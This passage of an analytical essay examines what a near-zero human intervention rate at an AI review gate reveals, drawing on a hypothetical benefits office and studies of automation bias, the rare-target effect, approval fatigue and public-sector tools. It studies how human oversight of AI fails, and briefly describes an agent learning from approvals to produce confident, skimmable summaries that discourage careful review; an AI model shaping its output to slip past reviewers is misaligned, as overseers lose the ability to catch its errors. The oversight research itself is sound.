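| 2 | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 33% |

A caseworker with a sensitivity of 2 can catch 60% of errors only if she also stops about 4% of correct recommendations, or roughly 400 a month. If the instruction to stop only clear errors lowers her false alarm rate to 0.03%, she will catch about 8% of errors. The instruction can therefore explain why there are so few false alarms even if the caseworkers are diligent, but it also implies that most errors get through the gate unless the caseworkers are exceptionally good at spotting them.

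Caseworkers could catch nearly all obvious errors, such as a decision addressed to the wrong person or a rent of £70,000 a month, without stopping correct files. If the office wants its review to catch these errors, a rate of zero is reasonable evidence that they are rare, provided the caseworkers look for them. It is not evidence about less obvious errors, such as a payslip that the system misread by a plausible amount.

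The office cannot calculate its caseworkers' sensitivity from an intervention rate of zero. Experimenters can measure sensitivity because they know which outputs are wrong. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, for example, used the theory in two online experiments where people checked information that an AI system had extracted. Even after an audit, an office with no interventions has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate that are both zero, which leaves the formula undefined. Langer and colleagues add that anyone who applies the theory to unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness. Until the office chooses one, q has no definite value for those outputs.

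### Deferring to a better system

A caseworker may also read every file, disagree with some recommendations, and approve them anyway because she thinks the system is more likely to be right than she is. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that organisations often build AI systems to make better decisions than human experts and then put those experts in charge of overseeing the systems.

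Suppose each file has two possible answers, one of them right. The caseworker finds the right answer 95% of the time and the system 99.9% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on about 509 files in 10,000, and the system is right about 500 of those. If she overrode the system every time they disagreed, she would correct nine or ten errors and introduce about 500 new ones. She should defer to the system unless she can tell which disagreements it has got wrong, for instance because she has a document it never received. The participants in the heart-sound experiment would have scored 90% in the opening block if they had accepted every answer.

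This reply defends the caseworker well, but it means that her zero intervention rate is not evidence about the system. She defers because the system is right 99.9% of the time, which she cannot have learnt from her own approvals. If an update reduced its accuracy to 90%, a caseworker who always deferred would approve 1,000 wrong recommendations and the office would still record zero interventions. The 99.9% figure has to come from tests that don't depend on her agreement.

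When 10,000 approvals include no intervention, not even a mistaken one, the caseworkers were almost certainly not judging each file independently and acting on their own view. This doesn't prove that they were rubber-stamping, because they may have had good reasons for working that way. But the office shouldn't count each approval as a second opinion.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent, and approvals often aren't. A caseworker who decides on Monday to trust the system has in effect approved every file that week. Suppose ten caseworkers handle 1,000 files each, and their habits produce a correlation of just 0.01 between decisions by the same person. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of cases by 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. The 10,000 approvals then carry roughly as much information as 910 independent ones,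 and the upper limit on the intervention rate rises from 0.03% to 0.33%. If each caseworker follows a fixed habit all month, the office has in effect only ten independent observations.

Errors can also cluster. Suppose all 200 errors in the audited month had one cause, an update that made the system read fortnightly wages from a large employer as monthly ones. A caseworker who noticed this would tell her colleagues, and they would stop the remaining cases. The office would therefore have had closer to one chance of catching the fault than 200. Even if its caseworkers had a 60% chance of noticing the fault, they would miss it entirely four times in ten. The 1.5% upper limit on their catch rate would then be far too low.

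People can be slow to notice such a change. In the heart-sound experiment, the system's accuracy fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. Afterwards only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that it had become less reliable, although they had overruled it on more than half of the recordings in the last block. Gaube and colleagues also warn that some signs of trouble appear only across many cases. If a system slightly underestimates the rent in one district, each file may look reasonable to the caseworker who handles it.

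The limits for the whole month also don't apply to each type of case separately. If 500 of the office's 10,000 recommendations are refusals, a month with no interventions puts the upper limit on the intervention rate for refusals at about 0.6%, twenty times the limit for all cases together. An overall error rate of 0.5% means 50 errors. These may be spread evenly over the files, or all 50 may be refusals, so that one in ten refusals is wrong. In that case, an auditor who drew 200 files at random from the whole month would expect to find ten refusals, only one of them wrong.

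## When the system really is reliable

A system can be good enough that caseworkers have nothing to correct. Much benefits work is repetitive. If an applicant's rent and wages match last year's and the tax records agree, both a competent program and any caseworker will almost always reach the right answer.

Caseworkers who judge independently would be expected to disagree with the system sometimes only if some files leave room for disagreement. If two experts would differ on only one file in 100,000, the chance of no disagreement in 10,000 files is about 90%. An office that used its system only for straightforward renewals could have careful caseworkers and still record zero interventions for several months.

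### How errors can be absent at the gate

If the system rarely makes errors, tribunals should seldom reverse its refusals, the office should seldom have to correct a payment later, and someone who re-examines a sample of files without seeing the first decision should find little wrong. The timing of a drop in interventions can also help explain it. A drop in the week of a software update suggests that the system improved, but if the office doubled each caseworker's queue that week, the drop suggests that caseworkers began reviewing less carefully.

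The office may also send hard cases elsewhere. Suppose it receives 12,000 applications a month, and a rule sends 2,000 to specialists because they involve self-employment, family loans or missing documents. The specialists decide these cases without a recommendation from the system, and the other 10,000 are easy. The office should then have a record of 2,000 referrals, and the specialists should take longer over those files and disagree with each other more often. But the rule only picks out files that look difficult. If the system misreads a payslip by a plausible amount, the file looks easy and goes to a caseworker with the rest.

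Or another program may correct the system's faults before a caseworker sees them. It could compare the wages on each payslip with the employer's tax return, and make the system read the payslip again if the two differ. Its log might show 300 corrections a month while the caseworkers' log shows none. The error rate at the gate is low because the check works, even though the system regularly misreads payslips. If the check failed, the caseworkers would face 300 more wrong recommendations a month after a long period of seeing hardly any.

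### Fewer interventions and better results

A falling intervention rate is good news if a separate measure shows that the work has improved. In Anthropic's internal figures for Claude Code, for example, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while success on the hardest tasks doubled. A drop in users' attention alone would not explain the rise in success.

However, Anthropic used Claude to decide whether each task had succeeded. If Claude and users both accept work that merely looks finished, both figures would improve without the work getting better. The figures also cover different sessions, since the number of interventions is an average over all sessions and the success rate covers only the hardest of four categories. Anthropic's post doesn't give the success rates themselves, so the doubling could be from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%.

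Success is easier to judge in robotics, where it's clear whether a robot has tightened a screw. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a robot learns a task by trial and error while an operator watches. When the robot goes wrong, the operator takes over with a hand controller, and the robot's program learns from the correction. On almost all of the tasks, the robots reached near-perfect success within 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

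Researchers in this field usually measure interventions during training and then test the trained robot separately. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) disabled the operator's pedal for the test, so that the operator could stop the robot in an emergency but not rescue it. Rescues can hide a robot's failures. In *Mulligan* (2026), robots and operators together completed 98% of 1,009 training episodes, and at least 90% in every round, even though the robots' own success rates were low at first.

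In *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the intervention rate on one task fell to zero over four rounds of training. People took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the last. Training also raised average success across four tasks from 23.8% to 77.5%, and automatic recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. Together, the fall in interventions and the rise in success are good evidence that people intervened less because the robots needed less help.

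But part of the improvement comes from the system correcting failures before anyone steps in. When a robot fails, for instance because a ring has caught on the tip of a peg, the system tries its own recovery and calls a person only if it has none that works. Seven episodes are also very few. Even if people still had to take over in 35% of episodes, seven in a row without a takeover would happen about one time in 20.

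*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on five tasks. It started with the method of Luo and colleagues and added either its own program, which detects and corrects stalled attempts, or an existing add-on, which predicts failures and learns to recover from them.

| Training method | Share of training steps under human control | Success in later tests |
|---|---|---|
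| Original method | 34.3% | 81% |
| With the existing add-on | 24.6% | 77% |
| With the new program | 14.6% | 88% |

Both additions reduced the operators' work, but the robots succeeded more often with one and less often with the other. Each success rate comes from only 100 test episodes, so either difference from the original method could be due to chance. The drop in human control was much larger, but nobody could have inferred from it whether the robots had become better at their tasks.

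A robot can also fail often without anyone intervening. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), people had to step in during 30 of 456 episodes (6.6%), yet human assessors found that the trained robots succeeded 71.9% of the time. An intervention counted only if someone had to rearrange the objects by hand before the robot could continue, so a failed attempt that left the objects in a usable position did not count.

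### Noticing that the system has got worse

A reliable system can become unreliable after an update, a change in the law or a redesigned payslip. The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues tested whether medically trained people would notice when an AI system's accuracy fell from 90% to zero over four blocks of ten recordings. The participants were 18 final-year medical students and 30 physicians. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

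Participants' accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. Each question had only two possible answers and the system was always wrong in the last block, so participants would have scored 100% by reversing every recommendation and about 50% by tossing a coin. Only 12.5% reported the system's decline without prompting, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

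The researchers had expected people to do better if they formed their own view first. They randomly assigned half of the participants to classify each recording before seeing the system's answer, then let them revise their classification. In the last block, this group was right 52.08% of the time, compared with 64.58% for the group that saw the system's answer first.

The first group's initial answers did not become less accurate over the four blocks, so some participants must have abandoned correct answers after seeing the system's wrong ones. The group's confidence in its own judgement also fell sooner than its trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues had told participants that the system's validation accuracy was 96%, and they tentatively suggest that this figure made participants doubt themselves. If so, a good record can make people less willing to act on an error they have seen.

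Unlike in clinical work, participants had no patient in front of them and little other clinical information, and nearly half reported no professional experience. The system also deteriorated much faster than most real ones would. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results, and the mismatched pictures make the last block especially hard to interpret. Schlicker and colleagues expect oversight to be even harder in a clinic, where physicians are tired and short of time, and faults may be subtler.

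Few participants noticed the decline, but someone counting how often they disagreed with the system probably would have. Participants overruled the system on 58% of the recordings in the last block, compared with at most 29% in the first. An intervention rate can therefore reveal a fault that individual reviewers haven't recognised, as long as they are still judging each case.

The benefits office can't be sure of getting such a warning. If the system's error rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, it would make 90 more errors a month. Caseworkers who catch 60% of errors would intervene 54 more times, and a manager would see the jump. Those who catch 2% would intervene about twice more, which a manager could easily mistake for chance. The office can't tell which kind of caseworkers it has from a run of zeros before the change.

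### Why people miss rare errors

A reliable system can make reviewers worse at catching errors. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, a finding psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, a simplified version of screening baggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, their miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

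Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read just those 100 cases, half of which showed cancer. Radiologists had missed a much larger share of the cancers during ordinary work. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, screening in North America is likely to involve three or four cancers per 1,000 women. A reliable AI system might make errors even less often than that.

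*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets become rare, people require stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items shows no consistent change. A caseworker affected in this way would still read each file, but would let more doubtful recommendations through. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Both the demand for stronger evidence and the lapses of attention could occur at a review gate.

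The effect may be weaker in an office than in these experiments. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, perhaps because researchers published striking results more readily than modest ones. The effect was also stronger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, and caseworkers rarely get such feedback. In some classification experiments without it, people became more willing to report a target as targets grew rarer. Searching an image for a tool is also quite different from checking a payslip against a tenancy agreement.

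Few of the studies examined targets that appeared less than 1% of the time, although a reliable system's errors would usually be that rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This suggests that a reviewer may catch a familiar kind of error but miss one that almost never occurs.

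A more reliable system can be much better overall even if people catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose the benefits system improves from 200 errors a month to 20, and the caseworkers' catch rate halves from 60% to 30% because errors have become rare. Escaped errors fall from 80 a month to 14. Caught errors fall from 120 to six, a factor of 20, while total errors fall only by a factor of ten, so the intervention rate exaggerates the improvement (leaving false alarms aside). If an update then brings back the old error rate and caseworkers still catch only 30%, 140 errors escape each month, compared with 80 before the system improved.

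### Evidence for attributing a zero to reliability

Before the benefits office attributes its zero intervention rate to the system's reliability, it needs an error rate that doesn't depend on its caseworkers' approvals. It could have someone re-examine a random sample of approved files from the same month. By the rule of three, it would need about 3,000 files without an error to claim a rate below 0.1%. To make the same claim about refusals alone, it would need about 3,000 refusals without an error, which would take six months to accumulate at 500 a month. The claim would still be limited by how well the second examiners recognise errors.

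If the office refers hard cases to specialists or uses a program to correct faults before the gate, it should also report how many cases it referred and how many faults the program corrected, and check whether those numbers have changed. It should be able to explain, from the caseworkers' instructions and the kinds of file they receive, why nobody stopped a correct recommendation.

All this evidence applies to one version of the system and one mix of cases. The office should therefore repeat the sample after an update or a rule change, and at intervals in between, since a system's results can get worse without either. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able than busy physicians to detect such changes, because they can monitor results across many patients. At the benefits office, managers would do this monitoring.

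Past faults can also help the office interpret a low rate. If caseworkers intervened more often in a week when a bad update reached the gate, the office has some reason to think the rate would rise again with another bad update. If the rate stayed at zero while wrong recommendations were going out, the system's reliability can't explain that zero, and the office has to look at how its caseworkers review files.

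## When reviewers approve without checking

Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office has enough time to review each file, can open every document in it and may change any recommendation. She may still come to approve files without reading them, even if she is neither lazy nor dishonest.

### When looking stops paying

Suppose a reviewer takes ten minutes to check a file properly and recognises 70% of the errors in the files she checks. If the system's recommendation is wrong in 2% of files, she finds an error in about one file in 71, or about once every 12 hours of checking. If the system improves until only 0.1% are wrong, she finds one in about 1,430 files, which takes about six weeks of full-time work.

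Six weeks of checking may be worth spending to prevent one eviction, but the reviewer decides whether to check one file at a time. The chance that her check will change the outcome of any single file is 7 in 10,000. Each check takes ten minutes of her day, and the benefit of a caught error goes to an applicant she has probably never met.

The reviewer also has to estimate the system's error rate from experience. While she reads the files, she has some chance of noticing that an update has made the system worse. Once she stops reading, she sees no errors, so she has even less reason to start again. A tribunal reversal could change her mind, but it comes months later and she may never hear of it.

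### How the AI's answer shapes the review

A caseworker who does open the file usually sees the recommendation first. An initial answer can pull a person's later judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. All ten suggestions in the first set were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. In the second set, 12 of 40 were wrong.

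| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists overruled some of the suggestions, so they were not rubber-stamping. Anyone who rated an image correctly after a wrong suggestion, or wrongly after a correct one, had overruled the suggestion. The inexperienced group therefore overruled at least about 20% of the suggestions. A manager who saw only that rate might have thought the group was checking carefully, but when the suggestion was wrong, about 80% of the group's ratings were wrong too.

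Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that the readings had no clinical consequences and that a system in clinical use would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40. The figures also compare images that had right suggestions with images that had wrong ones, so they don't show how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 images without suggestions. Some of those images may have been harder, though that is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points.

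In a smaller experiment described by Sánchez, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI while researchers tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they looked at these cancers less often and for less time when using the AI. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary screening. But the result suggests that a reviewer can overlook something because the system didn't point to it. A caseworker might similarly skip a bank statement that the recommendation doesn't mention.

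People also anchor on advice from other people. Sánchez cites another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Having an experienced colleague draft the recommendations would therefore probably not solve the benefits office's problem.

### Approval as a habit

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that occurs when people approve an agent's requests very often. They explain it with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. People use fast thinking for routine decisions and don't easily switch to slow thinking mid-task. A caseworker who has just approved 40 simple renewals may therefore give the next file, a refusal, the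 same quick glance. The 97% approval rate for single actions in Claude Code may partly reflect this habit.

People can also get used to checking something easier than the output itself. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed automated tests. A caseworker might check the applicant's name and the total on the letter but not the payslip.

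Reviewers' increasing speed is weak evidence that they are approving without checking. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, the radiologists in the mammography experiment took less time per image as they went on. They may have become less careful, or they may have learned to use the software.

### Frequent overrides and biased decisions

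People can overrule an AI system often and still absorb its bias. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

The researchers first had 528 other people act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a test of work performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left out both. Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from a generic model, a fair model or no model, and earned money according to how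 a chosen applicant had performed.

The professionals followed the advice only weakly. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is good, and contrast it with automation bias.

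But the advice still changed the results. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair models they showed no preference, and with the generic models they discriminated against women. They were no more likely to follow the fair models than the generic ones, even though the researchers had told them that relying on a generic model could lead them to discriminate.

If each choice against the model's advice counted as an override, the professionals' override rate would have been nearly half, yet they did not prevent the discrimination. A high override rate therefore does not prove that review is effective. Their task is only loosely comparable to a review gate, because they had to choose between two people each time, while a caseworker can accept the recommendation with one click. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and said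 they lacked feedback on whether decisions had turned out well.

### Training and nudges for physicians

Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. One group received unaltered advice, and the other received advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three cases. The group given flawed advice scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped without removing the problem.

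In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a way to make physicians more critical of AI advice. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. The physicians could choose whether to consult the advice.

The control group saw only the advice. The treatment group also received a nudge, a prompt meant to influence behaviour without restricting choice. It showed the physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and marked the advice in each case with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green signal. The researchers based the rating on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

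Reviewers scored each physician's reasoning against an expert marking scheme without knowing which group the physician was in. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be slight or substantial. The score measures the quality of diagnostic reasoning, so it doesn't show how many of the wrong recommendations the physicians rejected.

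The trial also cannot separate the effect of the general reminder about accuracy from that of the signal on each case. If most of the effect came from the signal, the physicians may have been following a second automated opinion instead of examining the first more closely. A similar signal could still help at the benefits office by directing caseworkers to the files most likely to contain errors. But if the models behind it shared the system's mistakes, it would reassure caseworkers about the recommendations they ought to question.

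### High agreement in public offices

Some public authorities have reported agreement rates almost as high as the benefits office's. Poland used to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. A computer calculated each person's profile from their answers to set questions, and job-centre clerks reportedly changed only about 0.6% of the results.

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the government's own evaluation found that 44% of the local job centres that employed the clerks considered profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% of local job centres wanted the system changed. If the clerks shared this view, trust in the computer can't explain why they changed so little. They may have approved profiles out of habit. Another possible reason is that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, as reported by HIIG, a Berlin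 institute that studies the internet and society.

The system's reliability is an even less convincing explanation. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable. They also found that the designers had misapplied a statistical model and fitted the formula to their assumptions instead of their results. These faults make wrong profiles likely, but they don't show how many there were. The government eventually decided to scrap the system.

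Spanish police use a program called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. An officer asks her a series of questions and enters the answers, and the program returns a risk level from none to extreme. Officials said officers accept this level about 95% of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same percentage, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study. The later reports may be repeating that figure, so it's unclear whether anyone has measured the rate more than once.

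The 95% figure also leaves out any influence officers had before the score appeared. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger might interpret an ambiguous answer in a way that raises the score, and then have no reason to change it.

Spanish Interior Ministry figures reported by The New York Times show that about 8% of women rated at "negligible" risk and 14% of those rated at "low" risk reported further harm. Since 2007, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had received a negligible or low score.

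This comes closer to an error rate than anything available for the Polish profiles, because it doesn't depend on whether officers agreed. But a risk score is a forecast, and harm to a woman with a low score doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong. If "low" means a risk of one in seven, a 14% rate matches the forecast. The 55 killings are also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the women assessed received low scores. If most did, most victims could have low scores even if the program distinguished well between high and low risk.

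These figures don't show whether the officers had evidence that should have made them raise a score. According to a copy of Eticas' findings in the AI Incident Database, officers raised scores less often when they felt overworked, which suggests lack of time may also have played a part. Spain announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), so the 95% figure applies to the earlier version.

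In Catalonia, prison staff reportedly change about 3% of the scores from RisCanvi, a tool for assessing the risk that prisoners will reoffend. It would be hard to find out how many of the scores are wrong. If a high score keeps a man in prison, nobody can observe whether he would have reoffended after an earlier release. Following up released prisoners would mainly reveal scores that were too low. Without an error rate, it is impossible to tell from the 3% whether staff correct most mistakes or hardly look for them.

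Even a data protection authority can infer too much from how often reviewers agree with a tool. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, discusses a tool that Durham police in England used to assess the risk of reoffending. It calls the officers' frequent agreement with the tool "a classic case of automation bias", but gives no error rate, and the officers would also have agreed often if the tool was usually right. Elsewhere the briefing uses a better criterion, whether people accept an output mainly because it comes from an automated system, but a count of approvals doesn't record people's reasons.

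Whatever the answer, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that a system is in effect deciding alone where people rely heavily on its recommendations. The benefits office could apply this rule to its refusals while it investigates why its intervention rate is zero.

### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents gradually makes people less able to oversee them. Someone who hands her work to an agent gets less practice at it, so she finds it harder to follow the agent's work and recognise when something is wrong. A newcomer who works with the agent from the start may never learn the job well enough to check it. Mitchell and colleagues build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which described how automation can erode the skills that operators need when it fails.

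Approving without checking could also create a feedback loop. Developers may train an agent on the approvals it receives, and tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agent would then learn to write more summaries like these, which would make careful review even less likely.

The position paper has no experiment of its own and relies on the studies it cites for evidence. Some of that evidence is programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether a reviewer catches fewer errors after months of overseeing an agent.

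Colonoscopy offers more direct evidence about skill. Sánchez found only one study that measured doctors' unassisted performance after they had become used to AI. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues, followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that introduced software for detecting adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. In the three months before the introduction, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI.

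The researchers did not assign doctors at random to use the software, so a change in the patients or the season could account for some of the drop. The study also measured how well doctors found adenomas on their own, not how well they checked a system's output. An endoscopist could become worse at finding growths unaided but remain just as good at judging the ones the software marks.

AI can also improve results while it is in use. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which detection software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Doctors might therefore lose some skill and still serve patients better, until the software fails or they have to work without it.

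Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. This difference explains why oversight is difficult, but not why people would get worse at it over time. To test whether they do, researchers would have to measure the same reviewers' catch rates over many months and compare them with those of people who kept doing the work themselves.

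One proposed remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. In the heart-sound experiment, however, participants who did this were less accurate in the final block than those who saw the AI's answer first. Another proposal is regular work without AI, which would give caseworkers practice and show the office whether they could still decide a case themselves.

### What unchecked approval predicts

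If the benefits office's caseworkers are approving files without checking them, their catch rate will probably be low even though they have the time, documents and authority to intervene. They will probably also give easy and hard cases about the same amount of attention, whether the file is a simple renewal or a refusal that depends on four payslips and a family loan.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that don't rise with the complexity of the work, and for reviewers who don't ask for more information when the stakes rise. They also treat declining disagreement over time as a possible sign that people are deferring to the agent. That sign is less useful on its own, because disagreement would also decline if the agent improved.

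The pattern of checking can help identify the cause. A caseworker who saves effort because errors are rare will probably still slow down for a refusal and read more closely after a colleague finds a mistake. One who approves out of habit may do neither. A caseworker who is anchored by the system's answer may spend a long time on a difficult file and still agree with a wrong recommendation, but she will probably do better on a similar file without seeing the system's answer. If she does just as badly without it, she may lack the skill or documents to decide the case.

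Anchoring alone is unlikely to produce 10,000 approvals without an intervention. Even the inexperienced radiologists overruled about a fifth of the suggestions, though wrong suggestions misled them most. A habit of approving everything fits the office's record better. But if caseworkers spend the same few minutes on every file, the reason may be a target for files per hour, so the office has to find out whether they were free to take longer.

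## When reviewers lack time, information or authority

A caseworker may want to check every file properly but be unable to. Too little time or missing documents lower her detection rate d, and a lack of authority lowers her action rate a. Any of these problems can bring the intervention rate close to zero, but extra staff would help only with a lack of time.

Gaube and colleagues break these conditions down further. To notice a problem, a reviewer must have access to the relevant information, pick it out, and interpret it correctly. To act on it, she needs what they call oversight capability: permission to intervene, the skill and willingness to do so, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with anyone else responsible. In a hiring process they analyzed with this framework, two people were formally in charge of oversight, so each might leave it to the other.

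The intervention also has to be feasible, which depends on its effort, cost and risk. A caseworker with the authority to change any recommendation will seldom do so if each change takes an hour and 40 files are waiting. A lack of time can therefore reduce *a* as well as *d*.

### How many files the staff can check

The benefits office's 10,000 recommendations a month come to about 500 each working day. Suppose three caseworkers each spend six hours a day reviewing them. Together they have 1,080 minutes, or about 2.2 minutes a file. For a real check, a caseworker has to open the payslips and bank statements and compare them with the recommendation. If that takes 12 minutes, the three caseworkers can check 90 files a day, or 18%. To check all 500, the office would need 17 caseworkers.

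If the caseworkers pick the 90 files at random, recognise 70% of the errors in them, and approve the other 410 files unread, they recognise 12.6% of all errors. At an error rate of 2%, that is about 25 of the month's 200 errors. A shortage of time would therefore explain why most errors got through, but not why the caseworkers stopped none. They are more likely to stop none if they spend the two minutes available on every file, because then nobody finishes a check.

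The 12 minutes is the least reliable figure in this calculation. If a check takes six minutes, the caseworkers can cover 36% of the files, and if it takes two, they can cover them all. The office could get a better figure by timing caseworkers on files they decide without the system.

Reviewers who can't check everything have to choose what to check. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, four groups of three had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for points the AI had awarded wrongly, concentrated on borderline answers, or chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. A caseworker who picks the easy files will mostly check recommendations that were already right.

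The benefits office could make the choice for its staff by requiring full checks on all refusals. If 25 of each day's 500 recommendations are refusals, these checks would take five of the 18 hours available. The time for each of the other 475 files would fall from about 2.2 minutes to 1.6, though neither is long enough for a real check. But the caseworkers would miss other kinds of errors, such as awards that are too low.

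### Denials signed in batches

The best-known case of very short reviews is PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a process at the American health insurer Cigna that the news organisation ProPublica reported on in March 2023. Software compares the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis code. If the pair isn't on Cigna's list of accepted matches, a doctor employed by the company signs the denial. Internal documents showed that these doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

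Cigna disputes the 1.2-second average, but another of ProPublica's figures allows a rough check. According to an internal scorecard, one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. If she had worked only on these claims for 40 eight-hour days, she would have averaged less than ten seconds on each. Even an average eight times the reported one would leave no time to read a patient's records.

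Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors never saw those records. One doctor described clicking through 50 claims in ten seconds. Cigna told the reporters it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, in Becker's Payer Issues, relays the company's later reply that physicians review claims individually and receive at most 50 at a time. The two accounts are compatible on batch size but differ on whether doctors examined each claim.

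On its website, Cigna adds that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that patients have already had the treatment by then, and that 94% of the claims go through automatically. The 94% figure describes the software's matching and doesn't show how often a doctor looked at a proposed denial and refused to sign it, which an intervention rate would measure.

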